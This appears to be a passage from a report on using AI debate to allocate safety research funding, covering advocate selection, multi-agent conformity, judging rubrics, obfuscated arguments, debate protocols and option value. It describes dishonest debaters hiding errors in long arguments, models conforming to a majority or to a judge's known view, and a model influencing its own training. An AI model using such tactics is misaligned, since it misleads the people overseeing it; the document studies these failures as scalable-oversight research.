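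The judge's own opinions may explain part of the result. When both sides wrote their statements at the same time, the judge's verdicts on a given question agreed about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs influenced its decisions, but they didn't measure those beliefs. If the judge tended to share the debaters' opinions, a model defending its own belief would often be arguing for what the judge already believed. It isn't clear how much of the advantage would remain with a neutral judge.

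### When every available model doubts the direction

Swapping roles is a natural way to separate the quality of a direction from the quality of its advocate. Suppose model X defends A against model Y and wins 80% of the debates. They then change sides, and X wins 40% while defending B. X has won 60% on average, so it is the better debater. A has won 80% of the first set and 60% of the second, or 70% on average. If the two effects simply add up, A's advantage is worth 20 percentage points and X's skill is worth 10:

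50 + 20 + 10 = 80, and 50 − 20 + 10 = 40.

This works if X believes in A and Y believes in B, because both models defend their own beliefs in the first set and argue against them in the second. It fails if both believe in A, because whoever defends A then has the advantage of believing the case. Swapping the models doesn't remove that advantage, which becomes part of A's 20 points. B may therefore lose every debate for a reason unrelated to its merits. But the models may also doubt B because it is a bad idea, and the win rates look the same either way.

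The organisers should therefore look for a model that favours B before any debate begins. They could borrow Carro and colleagues' method and ask each candidate model several times, in different words, how it would divide the 38 unassigned months. They should do this before describing the judge. When Carro and colleagues told models that the judge probably held the opposite view, the models often chose to defend the judge's side. When the models knew nothing about the judge, they rarely abandoned their earlier answers. If models can volunteer after learning about the judge, most may volunteer for the side the judge prefers.

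Asking each model separately is also better than asking a group. In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the answers AI agents gave to a group with their private answers to the same question. Agents often gave the majority's answer in public after giving a different one in private. Agents instructed to answer honestly withheld their disagreement less often, and discussion improved their group's accuracy more. Instructions to value cohesion had the opposite effect.

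Mansuri and colleagues use a simple model to work out when a small minority with the right answer can win over the others. Let *c* be the probability that an agent who disagrees with the majority hides it, and let *a* be the probability that an agent who hides its view then adopts the majority's. The other quantity, γ, measures how strongly hearing disagreement moves agents towards the right answer. It equals ρ(2*r* − 1), where ρ measures how readily agents reconsider and *r* is the chance that an agent who reconsiders ends up right. In each round, the minority grows through correction at a rate of (1 − *c*)γ and shrinks through conformity at a rate of *ca*. It grows overall if *c* is below

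*c*\* = γ / (γ + *a*).

With *a* = 0.5, ρ = 1 and *r* = 0.8, γ is 0.6 and *c*\* is about 0.55, so the minority can recover even if agents hide half of their disagreements. If *r* is only 0.55, γ falls to 0.1 and *c*\* to about 0.17. At *r* = 0.5, open disagreement gives the right answer no advantage. Mansuri and colleagues tested tasks with known answers, where agents can often recognise a correction. On a question such as whether B has a 1% or a 3% chance of success, *r* could be close to 0.5, so making the disagreement public may not improve the decision. The advocate also has to bring information that helps the others tell which estimate is better.

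Models that reason before answering hid their disagreement less often, but they were more likely to adopt the majority's answer in private too. Switching reasoning off made discussion more useful. A reasoning model that supports B could therefore stop favouring it while talking to a group that prefers A. The organisers should record the model's opinion and make it the advocate for B before it sees any other opinions.

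Agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence against B. In one experiment in Okawa's *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano discussed which shares to buy. At a low sampling temperature, which makes a model's output less random, a modest initial preference for American companies became a shared bias within one or two rounds, and returns were lower.

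Okawa adapts a model from physics that explains how this can happen. Let *m* be the group's average opinion, from −1 (everyone prefers one option) to +1 (everyone prefers the other). In the basic version, the next round's average is

tanh[β(*Jm* + *h*)],

where *J* is the pressure to conform, *h* is each member's initial bias and β is higher when there is less randomness. With *J* = 1 and *h* = 0.05, the group settles at about *m* = 0.05 if β is 0.5, which is a split of roughly 52 to 48. If β is 1.5, it settles at about 0.89, with 94% on one side. The members are equally biased in both cases. Okawa found that mixing different kinds of agents made the change less abrupt, which is one reason to search for B's advocate among several model families.

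If the search finds no model that supports B, a researcher who believes in B could write the main argument and let a model answer technical objections. The laboratory could also train a model on the literature behind B. This might produce a more competent defence, but the model's belief in B would not be evidence that B is promising, because it would come from that training. No published experiment appears to have tested either arrangement. The judge should at least know that every model consulted had doubted B, and that this doubt may partly explain B's win rate.

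### Speaking time and order

B's case takes longer to explain if the judge already knows what evaluations are but has never seen the theory. Before the timed argument begins, the organisers can give the judge a short background statement on every direction, written with its supporters. The two sides should then have equal space. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of about 200 words. A limit matters because some judges reward length, as Kenton and colleagues found in their training experiments.

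Speaking time should be allotted per direction, so if B has both a volunteer and a designated advocate, they should share one allowance. Otherwise, each side will try to qualify for more speakers, just as it would try to enter more versions of its direction on the list.

Speaking last is a considerable advantage. For each pair of models, Carro and colleagues ran 290 debates in which one debater spoke after reading the other's latest statement. The second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings. In older research on people, Schweiger and colleagues found that the order of presentation may also have affected comparisons between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry.

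Letting B's advocate speak last to compensate for neglect would help a bad theory as much as a good one, and nobody knows how large the advantage would be in a debate about research strategy. Instead, the debaters can write each round at the same time, without seeing the other's new statement. The organisers can then show the judge the exchange twice, with the sides in the opposite order, and average the decisions. If the debaters have to speak in turn, the organisers should run a second debate with the other side opening, because rearranging the statements from the first would make the replies incoherent.

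### What the judge should know about the assignment

People respond differently to a dissenter if they know someone assigned the role. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth began testing this in 1998. Participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. They all favoured a low amount. The messages they saw from the other three were scripted. Two agreed with them, and in some groups the third argued for a high amount, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases. According to Nemeth's account in Spirituality & Health, people who faced sincere dissent considered both sides more evenly, while those who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their own position.

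*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether it helps if a devil's advocate believes the assigned position. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed the same scripted objections in every condition. The accomplice was either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate, whose real opinion agreed with the role, contradicted it or was unknown. Afterwards, participants listed as many solutions as they could. They produced more solutions, and more creative ones, only after sincere dissent. A devil's advocate whom everyone knew to believe the argument did no better than the other two kinds.

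Announcing the role may cancel the benefit of choosing advocates by their beliefs. The AI evidence doesn't show whether that happens with models. When Carro and colleagues had a single model argue without an opponent, it won more often if it believed its position, whether it had chosen that position or been assigned it. But the judge's instructions didn't say which positions the experimenters had assigned. A funder also wants to know whether the final decision improves, but Nemeth's experiments measured how people think and how many ideas they have.

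A judge should not treat an assigned advocate's support for direction B as evidence that B is promising. Suppose a volunteer would come forward for 80% of promising directions and 20% of poor ones. A volunteer's appearance then multiplies the odds that B is promising by 80/20 = 4, so odds of one to three become four to three. An assigned advocate would appear in either case, so its presence leaves the odds at one to three. A sound argument or relevant result from an assigned advocate should still count as much as it would from anyone else.

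It would be hard to keep the assignment hidden. The funding rules are probably public, and a judge who knows that neglected directions receive advocates can guess which debater was assigned. A judge who finds out later may distrust the whole procedure. It would be better to assign every debater, including A's, and tell the judge so. Then the judge has no reason to discount one side more than the other for having an assigned debater. The organisers can separately report how many people volunteered to work on each direction, if they think the number is informative.

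Real supporters of B should still be able to speak. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups of three that repeatedly divided money between two options. Escalation, the tendency to keep investing in a losing course, fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. This task is closer to allocating a research budget than Nemeth's tasks are, and the result suggests that an assigned role can be useful alongside sincere dissent. It also means that B's supporters should expect the same scrutiny if B receives money and then makes no progress.

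When the judge is a panel of people, an AI advocate might make it easier for such supporters to speak. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), an AI devil's advocate joined the discussions of 12 groups, each with three senior members and one junior. It added a counterargument after about every eight messages. Participants were more satisfied with both the discussion and the result when the AI took part, and satisfaction improved most clearly among the juniors. These were the participants' own ratings, so they don't show that the groups made better choices.

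### Rewarding the advocate

An advocate that receives the same reward whatever happens has no reason to work hard. It can present a weak case for B, which lets the organisers say that B had a hearing. An advocate rewarded only when B wins will work harder, but it has no reason to admit B's flaws. Carro and colleagues explicitly instructed their debaters never to concede, and Kenton and colleagues' critic learned much the same habit in training. Once a judge realises that an advocate would defend every claim, it may start to discount the good ones too.

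Role-swapping can discourage half-hearted advocacy if each model's reward is its total over both sides. In the earlier example, X won 80% of its debates for A and 40% for B, a total of 120 points. If X makes little effort for B and wins only 25%, its total falls to 105. This incentive only works if X isn't biased toward funding either direction. People who support B should also be able to read the advocate's opening statement and ask once for a replacement. With unlimited replacements, they could keep rejecting advocates until they got one that exaggerated.

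A small penalty for conceding, and a larger one for being caught, gives the advocate a reason to give up weak claims. As an illustration, each side lists its main claims before the debate. A claim that survives the other side's challenge earns 2 points, one that the judge rejects costs 3, and one that the advocate withdraws costs 1. If *p* is the probability that a claim will survive, defending it is worth

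2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3

points on average. That is better than −1 only if *p* is above 0.4, so a debater who wants the most points will withdraw any claim with a lower chance than that. Raising the penalty for a rejected claim makes it concede more often.

Both sides need the same scoring, or B's advocate will concede openly while A's debater admits nothing. A debater could also collect easy points by listing obvious truths, such as the fact that theory needs few computers. To prevent this, the organisers can limit each side to five claims and let the opponent choose which ones the judge examines. The remaining weakness is that *p* measures what the judge will accept, so an advocate gains by keeping a false claim that the judge can't recognise as false. An independent person could check some of the surviving claims, and the organisers could tie pay to later milestones for predictions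 that nobody can check during the debate.

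## Judging the reasoning instead of counting the evidence

Even a capable advocate for direction B has less evidence to cite, because far fewer people have worked on it. Some of that difference may reflect merit, but much of it reflects past funding, so a judge who counts papers will tend to fund whatever the laboratory funded before. To weigh reasoning instead of volume, as the proposed rule requires, the judge has to know when more evidence is more informative, and has to assess reasoning without simply rewarding the more fluent debater.

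### When ten papers count as one

Suppose A's debater claims that the laboratory's existing test catches most of the false statements that AI models make to users. Before reading anything, the judge puts the odds of this at 1:4, a probability of 20%. The debater then cites ten papers, each of which would double the odds on its own. If the papers are independent, the judge should double the odds ten times, which multiplies them by 1,024 and gives 256:1, or 99.6%.

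But suppose all ten papers assume that models behave the same way in a test as in ordinary use, and that this assumption is the only doubtful thing about them. Then they are all sound or all unsound, so the other nine add nothing to the first. The judge should double the odds only once, to 1:2, or 33%.

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Say there is a 10% chance that a fault in the shared method makes every result favourable, whether or not the claim is true. If there is no such fault, each paper is certain to be favourable when the claim is true and has an even chance of being favourable when it is false. One favourable paper then multiplies the odds by

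1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8,

and ten multiply them by

1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 9.9.

The odds become about 2.5:1, a probability of 71%. An eleventh paper using the same method would raise the multiplier from 9.91 to 9.96, and more such papers could never raise it above 10. A single paper using a reliable, unrelated method would double the multiplier.

Bowkis and colleagues use a similar example, in which an AI agent writes ten papers, each giving evidence that the next AI system isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. Together the papers make the danger look small, but all ten may depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Even if each paper is correct within its stated uncertainty, the overall assessment can be badly overconfident.

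Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of such overlap. AI agents that write or review research may share training data, internal parameters and a flawed reward. Human reviewers may share biases. The research itself may share methods and concepts. Some overlaps are easy to see, such as two papers using the same technique, but others are harder to spot. Three results can depend on each other even when no two of them do. For example, if two people each toss a coin and a third records whether the tosses matched, any two of these results are independent, but together they determine the third. The overlap can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, the conclusions of every paper that assumed it couldn't would fail at once.

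As a partial remedy, they point to belief networks, diagrams that show which claims depend on which others and give each a probability. Engineers have proposed these for safety assessments. A judge in a funding debate could use a simpler version and sort the papers into groups that would fail together. If the ten papers form three independent groups, the judge doubles the odds three times and gets 2:1, or 67%. This undercounts the evidence if papers within a group overlap only partly, but it is much closer to the truth than doubling ten times. Asking an AI system to pick the few most important papers would also simplify the overlaps, but Bowkis and colleagues note that the judge would then have to trust its choice.

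### A rubric for the judge

Grouping the papers tells the judge how much evidence there is, but not whether it supports the decision to fund a direction. The judge can examine each side's case under five headings:

1. Stated premises: each side lists the claims on which its case depends, with a limit of five.
2. Valid links: the judge asks whether the conclusion would follow if every premise were true.
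3. Weakest step: the opponent picks the premise it thinks least likely, and the rest of the debate concentrates on that one.
4. Refuting result: each side names a result that would make it withdraw its case, and says when the laboratory could have it.
5. Shared assumptions: each side says which pieces of its evidence would fail together.

Much of this resembles rules that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed at OpenAI in 2019 and described in *Writeup*. They had people debate tricky physics questions before judges who didn't know the answers. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after ten minutes of reading, but in free-form debates, even motivated judges who spent about an hour fell short of that. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from their weak points. Under the revised rules, both sides wrote two to four short claims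 at the same time and then objected to each other's. A debater could concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round, and the judge decided the whole debate based on the last, narrow dispute.

Narrowing the debate this way creates a different problem. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues saw debaters make true claims within a misleading framework, so checking any one claim revealed nothing wrong. The second item on the rubric is meant to catch this. They later addressed the problem in a similar way, by letting debaters make the whole set of claims the subject of the next round and argue about which answer it really supported.

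Some experimental evidence also supports looking for the weakest step. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of handling expert-level questions on which two AI models disagreed. In ordinary debate, each model defended its answer to the end. In the alternative, the models looked together for the crux, the specific premise or inference behind their disagreement, and either could change its answer. Weaker AI judges chose correctly 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate. However, the models often reached agreement, which left the judge little to decide, so the gain may come more from the models correcting each other than from the judge understanding the crux. The method also assumes that the models cooperate in good faith. Debaters who are rewarded for winning have no reason to, so the rubric lets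 the opponent choose the weakest step.

Applied to the two directions, the rubric might produce the following entries.

| Item | A: extend the test for false statements | B: a theory of when good behaviour in training carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | The existing test works. The team can extend it in four months. Models behave the same in the test as in use. | Carry-over follows regular patterns. Researchers can find them in small models. They also hold in large models. People can measure what the theory requires. The theory arrives in time to affect training. |
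| Links | Valid if the new cases matter to users | Valid if developers would act on the theory's predictions |
| Weakest step | Models behave the same in the test as in use | The patterns also hold in large models |
| Refuting result | Models that pass the test make as many false statements in use as models that fail it | A theory built on small models predicts larger ones no better than a simple guess |
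| Shared assumption | All ten papers assume that test behaviour matches use | All the early experiments used one family of small models |

The entries make the dispute over B's chance of success more specific. If each of B's five premises has a 50% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, B has a 0.5⁵, or about 3%, chance of success. A's debater, who thinks the chance is only 1%, may accept four of these figures but give the third premise, that patterns found in small models hold in large ones, a 16% chance. The two sides can then argue about that premise, and previous research may provide evidence on it. B is worth 500 units if it succeeds and A is worth 9 on average, so B needs a 1.8% chance to match A. With the other four premises at 50%, the third would need a probability of about 29%.

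The rubric may also lower the value of A. Suppose there is a 50% chance that models behave differently in use, which would make the extended test worthless. Unless the original estimate already allowed for this, A's average value falls from 9 units to 4.5. B would then be better even at a 1% chance of success, where its average value is 5 units.

A debater can make a rival's case look hopeless by adding premises to it, since ten premises at 50% each give a chance of only 0.1%. Each side should therefore list the premises of its own case, and the opponent should be able to add one only by showing that the case fails without it. But a side writing its own list has an incentive to keep it short, and may hide two doubtful claims in one premise. The judge can split a premise if half of it could be true without the other half.

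### The limit on step-by-step checking

The rubric assumes that an opponent who knows a case is wrong can say where the error is. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* (2020) that opponents in their physics debates often couldn't. A debater could make a long argument for a false answer in which nearly every step was correct. Both sides knew the conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

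They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number that a quick test shows isn't prime. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can split the claim into two parts, that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. At least one part is false. But an opponent who could reliably identify a false part each time the debater divided the range again could find the factors, which nobody knows how to do for a number this size. The honest side can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound.

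A judge might see through this example, because checking the quick test is much easier than finding the factors. Barnes and Christiano found less obvious versions for every physics question they studied. Honest arguments looked similar to the dishonest ones. The two honest arguments they wrote out had around 30 steps each when less than half complete, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to reach the right verdict.

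Checking steps at random helps only with some arguments. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge checks 20. If a single false step is enough to ruin the argument, the judge has a 2% chance of finding it. If it takes at least 100 false steps to ruin the argument, the judge has about an 88% chance of finding one when the argument fails. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument checked this way only if it is small or remains correct unless it contains many errors.

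The incentives are flawed because a debater benefits from making an argument longer when the opponent has to find the error. The five-premise limit reduces this advantage. A judge can also count unexplained complexity against the side that introduced it, though this will sometimes penalise a research direction that is complicated for good reasons.

Two debate protocols try to solve the problem mathematically. In the first, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a probability to dispute, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If the prover has hidden an error so well that it can't find the error itself, it also can't tell which probabilities are wrong. Its challenges are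 then no better than guesses, so it gains almost nothing by lying.

However, an honest prover can win only if the two debaters have similar abilities and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, but someone has to establish that the evidence is independent, which is the difficulty with the ten papers.

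*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees. Honesty is the best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other side does. The earlier protocol guarantees honesty only on average over many questions, and the estimator's winning strategy may depend in a complicated way on what the prover does.

Li and colleagues explain it with a claim that is true if most of the papers in a field are correct and support it. Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half really do, so at least one-sixth of all the papers are ones that she has misdescribed. Bob picks a paper at random from her two-thirds. His chance of picking a misdescribed one is at least

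(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

After eleven such picks, Bob has about a 96% chance of having caught Alice. But if she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake would change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob win immediately if he shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

The measure of sensitivity, ρ, is 4 in the two-thirds example. For an argument in which all of *n* steps must hold, it is *n*. If the debaters break claims into smaller ones *d* times before a person judges the last one, each run catches a false claim with a probability of at least

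1 / ρ^*d*.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, one run has a 1/64 chance of catching the lie, and about 190 runs have a 95% chance. Checking everything could mean judging 99³, or about 970,000, small claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on the same arguments if it learns about human judgement only by asking people for answers.

The guarantee holds only if both sides accept a rule for combining the small claims, and that rule gives the right answer when the small claims are right. The honest side must also be able to answer the small claims and find a way of dividing the argument that isn't too sensitive. The person who judges the last claim must get it right.

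B's forecast meets few of these conditions. It has only five premises, so ρ is 5, which is low enough. But no person can correctly answer whether patterns in small models will hold in models that don't yet exist, and the premises have probabilities instead of true-or-false answers. The decision is also sensitive to errors of six percentage points in those probabilities, and nobody can estimate them that precisely. If each premise has a 44% chance instead of 50%, B's chance of success falls from 3.1% to 1.6%, B is worth about 8 units, and A wins.

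Parts of A's case do better, such as the claim that the current test worked on most of the models the laboratory tried. A person can check each model separately, and one mistake wouldn't matter much. The shared assumption is still a problem. If all ten papers depend on a false assumption, any paper picked at random will be faulty, but a judge who makes the same assumption won't notice the fault.

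Requiring every case to meet the conditions would therefore favour legible work again. It makes more sense to randomly check factual claims in both cases, such as what earlier experiments found, and to accept that the forecasts depend on the judge.

### Human and AI judges

So the choice of judge matters. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after an exchange with AI systems that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% with a consultant that argued for the right answer half the time.

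Consultancy was most harmful to people with mainstream views, who switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. Sceptics improved under both methods, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

Rahman and colleagues also measured whether people knew how reliable their judgements were. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. People scored 0.231 after a debate, barely better than that, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is clearly worse.

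In their study of 507 people, Carro and colleagues also tried several ways of combining opinions. In the best one, people read a debate and voted separately, and the more confident votes counted for more. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, as 63.0% of individual answers were correct before the discussion and 62.2% after. The AI judges differed widely. In most of the tests in the table, AI judges were given a true belief about the topic in half of the cases and a false one in the other half.

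| Study | Judges | Correct before | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Individual people | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Individual people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | People, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-4o, given a belief | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Carro and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a belief | 50.3% | 60.1% |
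| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, given a belief | 52.3% | 50.8% (no clear effect) |
| Carro and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B, no belief given | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The average for Claude Sonnet 4 combines two opposite changes. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges with a true belief, but fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those with a false one. The debate seems to have strengthened their existing beliefs. An AI judge that already favours evaluations might likewise read a good case for theory and end up favouring evaluations more strongly. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, judges given a false belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, although about four out of five still chose the wrong answer.

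Panels of AI judges helped only when their members were different models. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, some AI judges did better than people. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people and 69.8% for AI judges without such a role. The two studies used different claims and models, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, and both tested only questions with known answers.

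People have weaknesses too, especially when they know what an AI system recommends. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that GPT-4 was usually right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Their confidence in the answer rose during the research even when it was wrong. Many found nothing that contradicted the answer and took this as confirmation.

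Half of the participants also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look into when checking its answer. The list made no overall difference. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others and 75% for GPT-4 alone. Recchia and colleagues didn't test debates with several turns, so their result is only weak evidence about how well those work. It does suggest that a judge shouldn't see an AI system's preferred ranking of research directions before the debate, and that giving people a list of questions isn't enough to make them good judges. Giving them the rubric may not be enough either.

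It would be sensible for panel members to record their opinions of A and B, read the debate and then vote separately. Their confidence can help show when a decision is unsafe. In Carro and colleagues' study, judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right 75.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judgements, but made up little more than a quarter of the total. If most of the panel is unsure about B, the organisers could pay for more information before deciding. But they shouldn't treat high confidence as proof, because Rahman and colleagues found that overconfidence was worst among people who were more than 80% sure.

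### Which items reward polish

In a preregistered study of 369 people, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that presentation alone moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*). A rubric can make this worse if it mainly gives the judge more chances to reward good writing. AI judges may have the same problem. One rated arguments as clearer and better supported when the debater didn't believe them, and others have misjudged novelty.

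Stated premises and valid links are the items most likely to reward polish. Any capable debater can write a tidy list of premises, and the judge can confirm that the list exists without knowing whether it is complete. The judge can check the links in a formal proof, but in ordinary prose can mistake a smooth transition for a valid inference. The organisers could require both items and send back any case that lacks them, without giving extra credit for doing them well.

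The choice of an argument's weakest premise is harder to manipulate when the opponent makes it, because a debater choosing from its own argument would gain by naming a harmless premise. The judge's view of the chosen premise may still depend on which side explains it better, unless there is earlier research to consult.

Anyone can check whether a refuting result has a date, a measurement and a threshold, and later whether it happened. But a side may be tempted to choose a result that would almost never occur, so each side should state how likely the result is if its case is sound and how likely if it isn't. If B's theory would fail its prediction test 10% of the time when sound and 80% of the time when unsound, a failure multiplies the odds that the theory is unsound by eight. If the figures were 1% and 2%, the laboratory would hardly ever learn anything from the test.

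Shared assumptions are partly checkable, because papers usually report their methods, data and models. A's debater will want to deny any overlap while B's will want to exaggerate it, so whoever alleges a shared assumption should have to state it and list the papers whose conclusions would fail without it. The other side can reply with a paper that doesn't depend on it. This check will miss assumptions that nobody has noticed, so finding no overlap doesn't prove that the evidence is independent.

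The judge should therefore give the most weight to the last two items. The organisers can also have a neutral person rewrite both cases in the same plain format, then show some judges the originals and others the rewrites. If an item's score changes with the wording, that item is measuring presentation.

### Why evidence should still count

A critic could reply that this gives too much credit to clever argument. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves, without evidence. The argument for it was that light is a wave and waves need a medium, so light needs one too, and this could have scored well on the first two items of the rubric. Physicists gave up the aether only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. On this view, a laboratory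 should prefer A because experiments can show that A's supporters are wrong, while B's supporters may continue for years with an attractive theory and no results.

People can also have good reasons that they can't put into an argument. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge from step-by-step reasoning and knowledge from seeing many examples. They think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than experts can write out an argument that a layperson could check. In the earlier experiments at OpenAI, researchers avoided a question about how slinky toys behave because videos showed the answer but nobody could explain it. Debate wasn't meant for such cases, but much knowledge about research is of this kind. An experienced engineer who says that projects like A usually work may be right without being able to list the premises.

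The judge should not apply the rule too literally. The judge should refuse to count the same information ten times, but if separate teams using different methods and data reach the same result, each team's finding should count in full. A record of successful forecasts should also count, even if the forecaster can't explain them.

The critic's case is weaker where experiments can't correct mistakes in time. Physicists could be wrong about the aether for decades without causing serious harm. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that a wrong assessment of an AI system's safety may lead a company to release it before anyone discovers the mistake.

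Evidence also has to bear on the value of further work. A tenth successful paper on A's test may mean that little remains to be done. The more easily B's researchers could have obtained evidence, the more the lack of it should count against B. After two months of work, it should count for almost nothing. If B's theory still predicts no better than a guess after another 28 months of work, the judge should hold that against it, however well its advocate argues.

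## Calculating the value of keeping an option open

The laboratory can fund a pilot of direction B and decide about the rest later, so the judge doesn't have to choose between rejecting B and funding all of it. The rule on option value requires debaters to state how much being able to decide later is worth. The calculation can justify a pilot even when the direction looks like a bad bet, so a debater who only wants to win has good reason to manipulate it.

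### What a pilot is worth

The value of information is how much better a laboratory can expect to do if it learns something before choosing, leaving aside the cost of finding out. Information that couldn't change any decision has no value in this sense. Option value is a little broader, because a laboratory can also gain by waiting for other people's results, but for a pilot the two are the same.

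Some new figures make this easier to work through. Suppose B's pilot costs 2 researcher-months and succeeds with probability *q*. If it fails, further work on the theory would produce nothing. If it succeeds, the laboratory can run the full programme, which costs 20 months and has a 50% chance of producing something worth 100 months of ordinary work. After a successful pilot, the programme is therefore worth

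0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30.

Before the pilot, the staged plan is worth 30*q* − 2. If the laboratory instead commits to both stages at the start, it spends 22 months whatever the pilot finds, and B is worth 50*q* − 22. At *q* = 0.2, the staged plan is worth +4 and the full commitment −12. The difference is 16 because the staged plan has an 80% chance of saving the 20 months that the laboratory would otherwise spend on a theory that had already failed.

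B's debater might present all 16 as the pilot's option value. That would be an exaggeration, because a laboratory that couldn't stage the work would skip B and lose nothing. The pilot should be compared with the best choice available without it, which is worth zero at *q* = 0.2. The pilot's information is therefore worth 0.2 × 30 = 6, or 4 after subtracting the pilot's cost.

The pilot's result is worth most when the decision is close. If the laboratory could go straight to the full programme, it would expect to gain 50*q* − 20 months, which is zero at *q* = 0.4. Knowing the pilot's result would be worth 12 months at that point. At *q* = 0.9 it would be worth only the 2 months that the pilot uses, and at higher values of *q* the laboratory should skip the pilot.

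### Comparing B with A

Suppose direction A costs 10 months and reliably pays 15, a gain of 5, or 0.5 per month. B's staged plan takes 2 + 20*q* months on average, since the laboratory runs the full programme only if the pilot succeeds. Its gain per expected month is

(30*q* − 2) / (2 + 20*q*).

| *q* | Value if staged | Value if committed at once | Expected months if staged | Gain per expected month |
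|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −19.5 | 3 | −0.17 |
| 0.10 | 1 | −17 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 2.5 | −14.5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 4 | −12 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 13 | 3 | 12 | 1.08 |

B overtakes A at *q* = 0.15. A debater who raises the claimed *q* from 0.10 to 0.20 therefore reverses the ranking, and informed people could honestly disagree by that much about an untested theory. As with the threshold for *k*, the judge only has to decide whether *q* is above or below 0.15.

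Gain per month is the right measure if the laboratory can use any months it saves on other work of similar value. If it has to choose between A and B and has no other use for the time, it should compare the totals. A's total of 5 is then higher than B's 4 at *q* = 0.2, and B's total is higher only if *q* is above about 0.23. A laboratory with 38 unassigned months doesn't have to choose, because A and B together need at most 32. The debaters should agree on which situation the laboratory is in before they argue about *q*.

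### Why a long shot can go first

So far, a pilot has only made B acceptable, but a result in economics gives a reason to try the riskier project first even when the safer one is better on average. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagined a research department that wants a cheaper way to make some product. It can develop two technologies, alpha and omega, but will use only one. The interest rate is 10% per period.

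| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | 15 | 20 |
| Development time | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with a 20% chance, otherwise 0 |
| Value of developing only this one | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Value of starting with this one | 55.9 | 56.3 |
| Reservation price | 55.8 | 58.0 |

The department should start with omega, even though alpha is cheaper, faster, less risky and better on average. If omega works, the department can stop without paying for alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still available. Starting with alpha is less useful because the department would still want to try omega after a saving of 55. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives a similar example, in which a searcher who opens the safer box first should open the riskier one next whatever the first contained. In Weitzman's example, though, choosing the right order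 adds only 0.4 to a value of about 56.

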